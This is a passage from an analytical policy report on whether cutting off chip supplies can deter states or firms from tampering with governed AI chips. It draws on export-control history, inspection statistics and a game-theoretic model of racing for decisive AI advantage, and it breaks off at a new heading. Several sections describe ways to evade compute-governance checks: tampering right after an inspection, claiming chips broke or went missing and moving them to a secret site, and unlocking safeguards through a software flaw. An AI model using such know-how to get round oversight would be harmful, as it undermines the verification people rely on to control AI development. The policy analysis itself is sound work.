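Suppose suppliers cut off a Chinese state project at the end of 2026, when it has a million H100-equivalents, and the project then adds Chinese-made chips each year. The figures for its domestic supply are all projections. Epoch AI forecasts about a million H100-equivalents made with Chinese memory in 2028. The figures for the other two years are assumptions. The 2027 figure is 750,000, between this year's 500,000 and the 2028 forecast, and the 2029 figure is 1.5 million.

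The next table shows the project's computing power as a share of the rival's, with the rival growing 2.6-fold a year.

| Chips the project gets | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| A quarter of domestic output | 42% | 18% | 8% |
| All domestic output | 63% | 37% | 21% |

With all the domestic output, the project ends up with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what it had at the start. To get that output, it would have to take every suitable chip from China's own AI companies. A government could order this in an emergency, but it would be very expensive. Huawei's chips also deliver less of their rated speed than Nvidia's, so 21% is somewhat generous.

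A new ban on legal sales would also take little from this project, far less than from the importing state, because the project's legal supply of foreign chips was already small before the cutoff. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Chinese customers had bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia through official channels since 2022, fewer than smugglers had brought in.

### Which input changes the result most

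The growth of the rival's stock has the largest effect on the violator's relative position. The table changes one input at a time from a base case with 2.6-fold growth, no new chips and 10% breakdowns, in which the violator has 4.1% of the rival's computing power after three years.

| Input | Range | Violator's position after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the rival's stock | From 4-fold a year to growth with flat spending on chips | 1.1% to 14% |
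| Chips obtained after the cutoff | From none to all of China's output | 4.1% to 21% |
| Breakdowns | From 20% a year to none | 2.9% to 5.7% |
| Better algorithms, available to both | Any rate | 4.1% |

The rival's growth changes the result by a factor of 12, and new chips change it by a factor of 5. GPU breakdowns have little effect, so a more accurate failure rate would hardly change the penalty. Algorithms don't affect the results in this table, but they have the largest effect on a violator with a fixed task. For the cloud firm in debt, the rental price matters more than anything in the table.

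Nobody knows how fast the rival's stock of chips will grow over the three years that matter. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and they can't keep increasing that spending at the recent pace without borrowing heavily. If spending grows more slowly, a violator will keep more of its relative position, and the threat of a cutoff will weaken even if suppliers don't change their policy.

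## Whether suppliers would impose a cutoff and keep it in place

Every estimate of the violator's loss so far assumes that suppliers stop selling and don't start again. The American record on this is mixed. The United States has kept Huawei on the Entity List for more than seven years, but it lifted a ban on ZTE after three months and a halt on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China after about as long. A buyer deciding whether to tamper has to guess whether suppliers would cut it off, and for how long.

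### ZTE in 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, spent years supplying Iran with American technology in breach of the US embargo, and also shipped equipment to North Korea. In a March 2017 settlement with the US government, ZTE paid $892 million and accepted a seven-year ban on buying American goods (Commerce Department, 2018). BIS suspended the ban on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement and broke no more export rules.

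ZTE then told the government that it had disciplined or would discipline the employees responsible, but it had paid them bonuses. BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018. ZTE could no longer buy Qualcomm's processors or use Google's Android software, according to PubKGroup's *U.S. Lifts ZTE Sanctions*. On 9 May, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased.

The two sides had a deal by 7 June. ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its whole board and senior leadership, and keep a compliance team chosen by BIS for ten years. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, when the escrow money arrived, and replaced it with a new suspended ban lasting ten years. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

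PubKGroup attributes the reversal of the ZTE ban to an unusual intervention by the White House. Senators from both parties tried to restore the ban, but it stayed lifted. A law firm's alert, *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*, describes their amendment to the annual defence bill, which would have reinstated the penalties and required the president to certify certain facts before lifting them again.

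ZTE needed American parts for every phone it made, so the cutoff halted its operations far sooner than one would halt a data centre already full of chips. It had agreed to the penalty in writing 13 months earlier, so it can hardly have misunderstood it. It lied anyway, to avoid disciplining some of its staff. It probably expected that the government either wouldn't find out or wouldn't act.

The settlement also shows how a cutoff can make it possible to collect a fine. American courts could not easily have taken $1.4 billion from a company in Shenzhen, but ZTE paid to regain access to its suppliers.

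### How the length of a cutoff changes the threat

In the earlier invented example, an owner who is cut off loses 26 a year for five years. Suppose inspectors detect tampering 80% of the time, and suppliers always respond with a cutoff but resume sales after a while.

| Length of the cutoff | Owner's loss | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 6 | 5 |
| One year | 24 | 19 |
| Three years | 65 | 52 |
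| Five years | 99 | 79 |

A ban as short as ZTE's would hardly matter to this owner unless a large fine came with it. An owner that expects its government to negotiate an early end to the cutoff has much less to fear, even if it is sure inspectors will catch it tampering.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits that American rules set for China. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales there in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors.

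In December 2025, after an October summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips whose total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000. TPP is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

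Officials seem to have been keen to approve sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. But Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

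Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. Beijing began letting H200s in only in August, under its own case-by-case import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each buyer's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported that by November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

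An H200 does arithmetic at the same rate as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei can make this year using Chinese memory. A government willing to leave that much computing power in a warehouse is unlikely to fear losing it much, though the companies that ordered the chips may feel differently.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. The company stopped despite having American approval, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) points out.

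Washington was tightening other rules at the same time. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is American-owned. It also requires licences for chips going to data centres that provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies. On 23 November the government blacklisted Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

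As of early December 2026, Nvidia is not shipping licensed chips to China, Beijing is holding back most of those already sent, and Washington is closing the route through Southeast Asia. This could change again within months, as it has several times since April 2025.

These reversals weaken the threat of a cutoff against Chinese buyers, even when they tighten supply. A Chinese company that had followed every rule would still have lost access to new H20s in April 2025, so it has little reason to expect compliance to protect its supply.

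### What a cutoff costs the suppliers

The owner of the million-chip data centre would need to buy about $27 billion of chips in the first year to keep pace with the world. A supplier that cut the owner off would lose its share of those sales. The loss would be small in late 2026, because demand for AI chips exceeds what factories and memory makers can produce, and another customer would buy the chips. It would be much larger in a glut, so suppliers that would carry out the threat today might not do so then.

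Suppliers also want to keep customers for the long term, and a cutoff sends a large customer to look for alternatives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to open the Chinese market to the H200 while chips were already scarce. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, argues that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

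The US government now has money at stake too. If it received 25% of the full $2.4 billion, it earned about $600 million in one quarter from sales it was responsible for policing. That is a trivial sum for the United States, but a government will find it harder to keep a penalty in place if it profits from lifting it.

Congress is pushing the other way. At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors, and that the committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia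 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security.

An American supplier that knowingly sold to a Chinese violator would now be in serious political trouble. It is much less clear that Congress would react as strongly if the violator were a Gulf state or a European cloud company. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). His argument is about who the buyer is and would apply whether or not the buyer had tampered with anything.

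### Allied governments and a small agency

American law reaches many foreign suppliers directly. A US rule on foreign-made chips stopped TSMC from serving Huawei, and a similar rule for advanced AI chips still applies worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington could therefore require TSMC, and probably the Korean memory makers, to take part in a cutoff without waiting for their governments to legislate. It would still need those governments to tolerate this and help investigate evasion, and Japan and the Netherlands have been slow to follow US controls on chipmaking tools.

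BIS would probably have to judge the evidence and run the cutoff. CSIS calls the agency under-resourced for the job it already has and recommends more investigators and attachés in the countries that smugglers ship through. Huang conceded in his testimony that no company can stop smuggling alone, so suppliers can't simply make up for a weak agency.

A recent episode in US export control suggests how a cutoff could fail. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader licensing regime, and according to Quartz this raised doubt about whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) a year later to settle the matter. An unknown number of chips may have reached those subsidiaries in the meantime.

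In the other episode, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If other departments can take over writing a rule, they could presumably also take over deciding whether tampering occurred.

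ZTE's settlement offers one remedy for the staff shortage. It required the company to retain a compliance team that BIS selected, so BIS gained monitors inside a large foreign company without drawing them all from its own employees.

### When one supplier refuses and another sells

Whether a single refusal is enough depends on what the supplier makes. If TSMC refuses to make the logic die, the violator can't finish a chip of its own design. But if two of the three HBM makers refuse, the violator can still buy from the third, and the cutoff does little more than raise the price.

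Finished chips resemble memory in this respect. If Nvidia alone stopped selling to a violator, AMD would get the order. Nvidia would give up the revenue without doing the violator much harm, so it would have little reason to refuse the sale. TSMC can't solve this problem, because it makes dies for both companies and doesn't choose who buys the finished chips.

Suppose three companies could each supply the violator, and each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all three refuse is only 73%, and with ten resellers it falls to 35%. Voluntary refusals are therefore a weak basis for deterrence, and governments would have to bind every seller with the same rule. The January rule does this for licensed sales to China, since it covers AMD's MI325X on the same terms as the H200.

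For a buyer outside China, the sellers that American rules can't easily reach are mostly Chinese, and Huawei can't yet meet demand at home. A supplier's competitors may also have no spare chips during a shortage. These conditions make a joint cutoff easier to maintain in late 2026 than it would be if Huawei had surplus chips to export.

### Fixing the penalty in advance

ZTE's suspended ban is a useful model for governed chips. The seller could make every buyer accept a suspended cutoff as a condition of delivery. BIS would then only have to activate a penalty the buyer had already agreed to, rather than design one in the middle of a dispute.

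The November rule contains a looser version. Data centres that already provided significant computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, only about 760 H100s. This is the closest the United States has come to threatening an owner's future supply over how it uses chips it already holds. But the phrase doesn't specify how long or how large the restrictions would be, so an owner can't easily tell how much it could lose.

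Governments could go further and make the cutoff automatic once inspectors confirm tampering. The penalty would then take effect unless officials stepped in to stop it. That would make lobbying harder, and a buyer could no longer hope to escape the penalty because officials failed to act.

BIS recently tried another kind of automatic trigger. Its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions on a listed company to any company that it owned by half or more. The rule had operated for 41 days when BIS, after trade talks with China, suspended it for a year from 10 November (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

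How long an automatic rule lasts depends on the legal authority behind it. American export law lets BIS change its rules without prior notice or public comment, so it could impose a cutoff quickly and lift it just as quickly. Congress could make the cutoff harder to lift by writing the penalty into law, as senators tried to do after the ZTE deal. An agreement among supplier governments that none of them may resume sales without the others would have a similar effect, but nobody has negotiated one.

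### A stated way back

A violator with no prospect of getting its supply back has no reason to stop tampering once the cutoff begins. It will put its money into replacements, as Huawei did. Suppliers may also hesitate to start a penalty they can't see how to end.

The terms for restoring supply have to be strict enough that an owner doesn't gain by tampering and then settling. ZTE paid about $2.3 billion under its two settlements, had to replace its leadership and accepted ten years of monitoring. For governed chips, reasonable terms would require the owner to replace the altered chips, give inspectors records of what it ran on them, and accept more frequent inspections afterwards, though this would not undo the work already done on those chips.

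Minor cases need a quicker way to end a cutoff. The Chinese outlet Caixin (2025) reported in *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* that the electronics distributor Arrow resumed normal business, with BIS's approval, ten days after taking action.

### Errors and ambiguous findings

Automatic penalties can punish honest owners, because repairs, rough handling or a badly made seal could leave marks on a chip that look like tampering. Suppose, for illustration, that one intact chip in a thousand has such marks. Inspectors who examined 230 chips in an honest data centre would have a 21% chance of finding at least one, so a rule that cut off supply after a single suspicious chip would punish about one honest owner in five at each inspection of this size.

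Requiring three suspicious chips before accusing an owner lowers the chance of a false accusation to about 0.2%, but inspectors would then catch an owner who had altered 1% of its chips less than half the time. If they increased the sample to 530 chips and still required three suspicious ones, they would catch that owner at least 90% of the time and accuse an honest one less than 2% of the time.

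The calculation assumes that false marks are independent. One faulty batch of seals could put marks on thousands of chips in the same building, and a threshold of three would not protect the owner. Inspectors would need to open the suspicious chips and check whether anyone had changed the safeguards. The January rule's independent laboratories are a partial precedent, but they must have their headquarters in the United States, and a foreign government accused of tampering would want a laboratory that both sides had chosen.

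Some findings will stay ambiguous whatever the laboratory does. An owner might refuse entry for a week and blame a security alert, or report that a fire destroyed the selected chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable", even though those arrangements left contracts to examine. Governments would have to agree beforehand which refusals and losses count as violations. Otherwise, the supplier with the most to lose from a cutoff could always find a reason for doubt. Huang told the Senate he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and Nvidia had sold Megaspeed many thousands of chips.

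An automatic penalty can also make inspectors reluctant to report tampering. If one report will stop billions of dollars of deliveries, an inspector may prefer to call the evidence inconclusive. Splitting the penalty into two stages would reduce this pressure. Three suspicious chips could trigger an immediate one-month hold on deliveries while the laboratory examined them, and only a confirmed finding would trigger the full cutoff. In the invented example, an honest owner would lose about 2 from a month's delay, compared with just under 100 from a five-year cutoff, and suppliers could make up the missed deliveries afterwards.

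## Why a cutoff may not deter a bid for decisive AI advantage

An owner that is certain suppliers would cut it off might still tamper with its chips if it expects to gain a decisive advantage before it needs new ones. A decisive advantage is a lead in AI so large that rivals can no longer catch up or resist. Suppose a government believes that a year of unrestricted work in its million-chip data centre would give it such a lead. The chips it would have received in the second and third years would then be worth very little to it, because once it had the lead it could presumably get all the chips it wanted.

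If a government believes the chips it already has are enough to win a decisive AI advantage, it will expect a huge gain from tampering and a loss close to zero from a cutoff. Suppliers more determined to enforce the cutoff would therefore hardly change its decision.

Aarne and Petrie explain why a government might think this way. A state with better AI can use it to build even better AI and develop other technologies faster, so a modest lead could grow until nobody else could close it. They are particularly concerned about technologies that would undermine nuclear deterrents, such as missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. A state with such defences would have little reason to fear a trade penalty.

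A government that believes it can gain a decisive advantage in AI is equally hard to deter whether or not it is right. Nobody has such an advantage today, and perhaps nobody ever will.

### When it pays to keep an agreement

Aarne and Petrie test this worry with a simple game. Two great powers have agreed to limit how they develop AI. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side detects the other's violation, it drops the limits too, and the two race until one of them wins or the race ends in catastrophe. The model has four quantities:

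- *U(C)* is the value to each side of keeping the agreement, with the balance of power roughly as it is now. They set it at 1.
- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement.
- *P(doom)* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems.
- *P(W|D)* is the chance that a side wins the race if it is the first to defect, meaning the first to break the agreement.

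They value both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. The first defector wins only if the race avoids catastrophe and it then beats its rival, so neither side gains by defecting when

*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1

With *U(W)* = 1.5 and *P(doom)* = 0.1, the first two terms multiply to 1.35, so cooperation holds as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. If winning is worth 2 instead, the limit drops to about 0.56. The table gives the limit for other values.

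| Value of winning | *P(doom)* = 0.05 | *P(doom)* = 0.1 | *P(doom)* = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The value of winning matters a great deal, but it has the least evidence behind it of any of the numbers. Aarne and Petrie reason that it would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for a state content with what it has. They choose 1.5 as a compromise. Their figure for catastrophe has a little more support. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and an uncoordinated race would presumably be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

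They also give a probability of catastrophe above which defecting is never worthwhile, however likely the defector is to win. They print it as *P(doom)* > 1/*U(W)*, which seems to be a mistake, since their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U(W)*. The two formulas agree only when winning is worth 2. If winning is worth 3 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.4, the printed rule implies that defecting isn't worthwhile. But a defector sure of beating its rival would have an expected value of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, more than it gets by cooperating.

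Valuing a loss at 0 makes the agreement look more stable than it is, as they acknowledge, because most states would rather lose to another country than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.68 when winning is worth 1.5, and from 0.56 to 0.48 when winning is worth 2. If the limit is below 0.5, even a state with no head start would do better to race.

### Adding the cutoff

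The model has no term for a supply cutoff. If one side depends on foreign chips, a cutoff would lower its *P(W|D)*, because it would have to compete using ageing chips while its rival kept buying new ones. A cutoff would not change the value of winning. It might affect the chance of catastrophe, but nobody knows in which direction.

A cutoff can lower the violator's chance of winning only if the race outlasts the delay before the loss is felt. Let *a* be the defector's chance of winning without a cutoff and *b* its chance when a cutoff has had time to take effect. Let *q* again be the chance that suppliers impose the cutoff and keep it in place, and *h* the chance that the race lasts long enough for the cutoff to matter. Then

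*P(W|D)* = *a* − *q* × *h* × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a cutoff that takes full effect reduces the defector's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6. The table shows the defector's expected value of breaking the agreement when *P(doom)* is 0.1. A figure above 1 means the defector does better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it.

| Case | *P(W\|D)* | Winning is worth 1.5 | Winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
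| No cutoff | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| Suppliers and a long race both uncertain (*q* = *h* = 0.5) | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.35 |
| Certain cutoff and a long race | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.08 |

A cutoff that is sure to take effect deters an otherwise tempting violation when winning is worth 1.5, but not when it is worth 2. In the middle row, suppliers have an even chance of acting and the race has an even chance of lasting. Under those odds, the cutoff just fails to deter the defector even when winning is worth 1.5.

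For the threat to work in the easier case, *q* × *h* must be at least 0.3. If suppliers are certain to act, the threat works when the defector sees at least a 30% chance of a long race. If the defector thinks suppliers have an even chance of acting, it must see about a 60% chance of a long race. Suppliers can make up for some doubt about the length of the race by being more reliable, but not if the defector is convinced that the race will be short.

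How much a cutoff hurts the violator depends on how long the race lasts. If the violator and its rival start with equal stocks of chips and the rival's grows 2.6-fold a year, the violator can do about 76% as much computation as the rival over the first six months, but only 30% as much over the first two years. In a six-month race, a good algorithm or a few months' head start could easily make up the difference, but a two-year race would be much harder to win with its existing chips.

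### How much computing power a winning project would need

Estimates of the computing power that a dangerous project would need vary widely. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Its drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set the limits low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek's R1, which is already public, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

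By that standard, the owner of the million-chip data centre needs no more chips. If each H100 ran at a third of its peak speed, all million would perform 10^24 operations in about 50 minutes, and 10,000 altered chips would take three and a half days.

Belfield's forecast leads to the opposite conclusion. If the decisive model needed a training run as large as those possible by 2030, the owner's million chips would take more than six years to train it. A cutoff would then stop the project, or at least delay it until someone else had finished.

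The owner's position also depends on its rivals. An owner with a million chips would not lead an open race, since OpenAI alone probably has several times as many. It would be much better placed if everyone else were keeping a strict agreement. If other developers stopped at 10^24 operations, the owner could carry out a run 500 times as large in about 18 days. Tighter limits on everyone else let a violator gain more from the chips it already has, until its rivals find out.

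### How soon AI could speed up AI research

In the most common story about a decisive advantage, AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve the next generation, which does better research in turn. According to the draft treaty's commentary, this feedback loop could take anywhere from months to a few years to produce AI far beyond human ability. A cutoff would hardly matter if the loop took months, but it might decide the race if the loop took a few years.

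The best-known measure of progress towards this point is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. If the trend continues, time horizons will reach a working month in about ten months and a working year in just under two years.

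The estimated doubling time seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that would shift the dates above by only about four months.

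It is less clear what the horizons mean for research. Software tasks are easy to check automatically, which makes them easier to train on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests on tasks that are harder to check. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

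Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the trend implied that models could manage tasks 33 times as long as they actually managed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. If ability in real work grew as fast as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds much slower growth in real work at OpenAI, so the delay would be longer. Naam had no comparable figures for Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies.

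### What the AI companies report about themselves

The leading developers give quite different accounts of how much AI is speeding up their research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outsiders have come to checking. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

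The estimate is fragile, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August, the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one indicator in the private version of the same report implied a factor of 1.97.

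OpenAI is more cautious. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expects slower overall progress than its measures of coding and experiments suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's November figures that its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

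Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A month later, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International (2026).

These accounts may all be roughly true, because the companies use different models and measure different things. But a government deciding whether to tamper cannot see most of the evidence. If it assumes the worst about its rivals, it will conclude that the race is already short.

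The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, shortened its timelines sharply after reading METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. Their individual methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

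A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone. In that case, a violator could keep improving its AI on the chips it already had, even after its supply was cut off.

These forecasts deserve some weight, but they also show how quickly opinion can change. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish member gave a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029, and a less than 4% chance that by November AI would have sped up progress as much as the group now thinks it has. The biggest reason for the change was a single report, and outsiders can't read most of its evidence.

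Faster research shortens the race without making a cutoff take effect any sooner. Suppose a decisive lead would take three years of progress at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace of research, the race lasts 18 months, but the rival's new chips still arrive on the old schedule, so the violator misses fewer deliveries before the race ends.

AI also helps owners get more out of the chips they have. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those who used Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newer models, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This was a pilot with a single task, but a violator cut off from new chips would want to speed up its training code in the same way.

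### Turning better AI into power

Even if the violator develops the best AI in the world within a year, it still has to use that AI to gain power over other states, which may take much longer and require many more chips.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on what the models can do. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. Winning a contest between states involves a lot of open-ended work.

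If they are right, the violator will be only partway through reorganising its army, factories and government when its chips begin to fall behind. Running AI throughout its economy would take more computing power than training the model did. Meanwhile, its rival would be building the same capabilities with more and better chips. *h* would be close to 1, and a cutoff would be a serious threat.

Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about weapons. If a state needs huge numbers of drones to turn better AI into military strength, other states will be able to see it building them, even without governed chips. But Aarne and Petrie are not sure the state would need new hardware. It might gain a large advantage through cyberattacks, better strategy or very effective persuasion, none of which takes years of construction.

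Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument applies better to an economy than to a small secret project. A hospital takes years to change how it works, but an intelligence agency attacking foreign networks has fewer people to persuade. A violator could carry out a narrow plan like this with its existing chips well before they aged. But the plan would probably have to do lasting damage to rivals' ability to respond, because after a temporary disruption they would still have more chips than the violator and a good reason to use them.

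### How rivals respond

The violator's lead also depends on how long it can hide the violation. Once its rivals know, they can abandon the agreement and put their own chips to the same use. Aarne and Petrie expect this to keep *P(W|D)* close to 0.5 if the agreement relies on verification alone, because nothing in the rivals' chips stops them from responding the same day. If rivals could verify compliance almost in real time, a violator would have to win within hours of its first unverified work. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not think such a quick win was plausible.

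Governed chips that limit what their owners can do increase the risk of a bid for decisive AI advantage. If one state bypasses the limits, its rivals' chips remain restricted, and the rivals may need months to remove the safeguards before they can catch up. The violator would have the greatest advantage if it could use a software flaw to unlock all its chips at once.

Even with verification, the response itself does harm by suddenly freeing every party's large stock of chips for work that the agreement had banned. The race that follows could be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement prevented. In the model, a higher chance of catastrophe makes defecting less attractive, but if a violator defects anyway, everyone faces that risk.

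Detection takes longer when it depends on inspectors visiting the site. Suppose the owner of the million-chip data centre alters 1% of its chips just after an inspection, and each later inspection covers 230 chips, giving a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Inspectors would take about 13 months on average to find one if they visited yearly, and about five weeks if they visited monthly. Monthly visits would mean examining about 2,800 chips a year instead of 230, still very few out of a million.

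The proposed treaty's drafters estimated in 2025 that the United States would lose its lead over the nearest Chinese company in about six months if it paused on its own. If that is still roughly right, the thirteen-month delay under yearly inspections would give a secret project more than enough time to overtake a rival that was keeping to the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest tamper-resistant cameras in data centres, and chips that log when they lose power, so that nobody can secretly switch a chip off to alter it. Cameras could reduce the delay to a day or so if the owner had to open the machines to tamper with the chips.

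An owner might try to delay a cutoff by claiming that some chips had broken or gone missing, then moving them to a secret site. The story would be believable if enough chips really do go missing. Inspectors would still know that the chips were gone, but suppliers would have to decide whether to cut off an owner who might be telling the truth.

Early detection removes the violator's head start, but at best this returns it to an even race. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 and the violator values winning at more than about 2.2 times as much as keeping the agreement, an even race is attractive enough for it to defect, so no improvement in detection alone can deter it. A long cutoff can push its chance of winning well below one half. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 4, and a cutoff lasting several years would leave the violator with a 20% chance of winning. Defecting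 would then have an expected value of 4 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72, so the violator would do better to keep the agreement.

### Actors who hardly respond to sanctions

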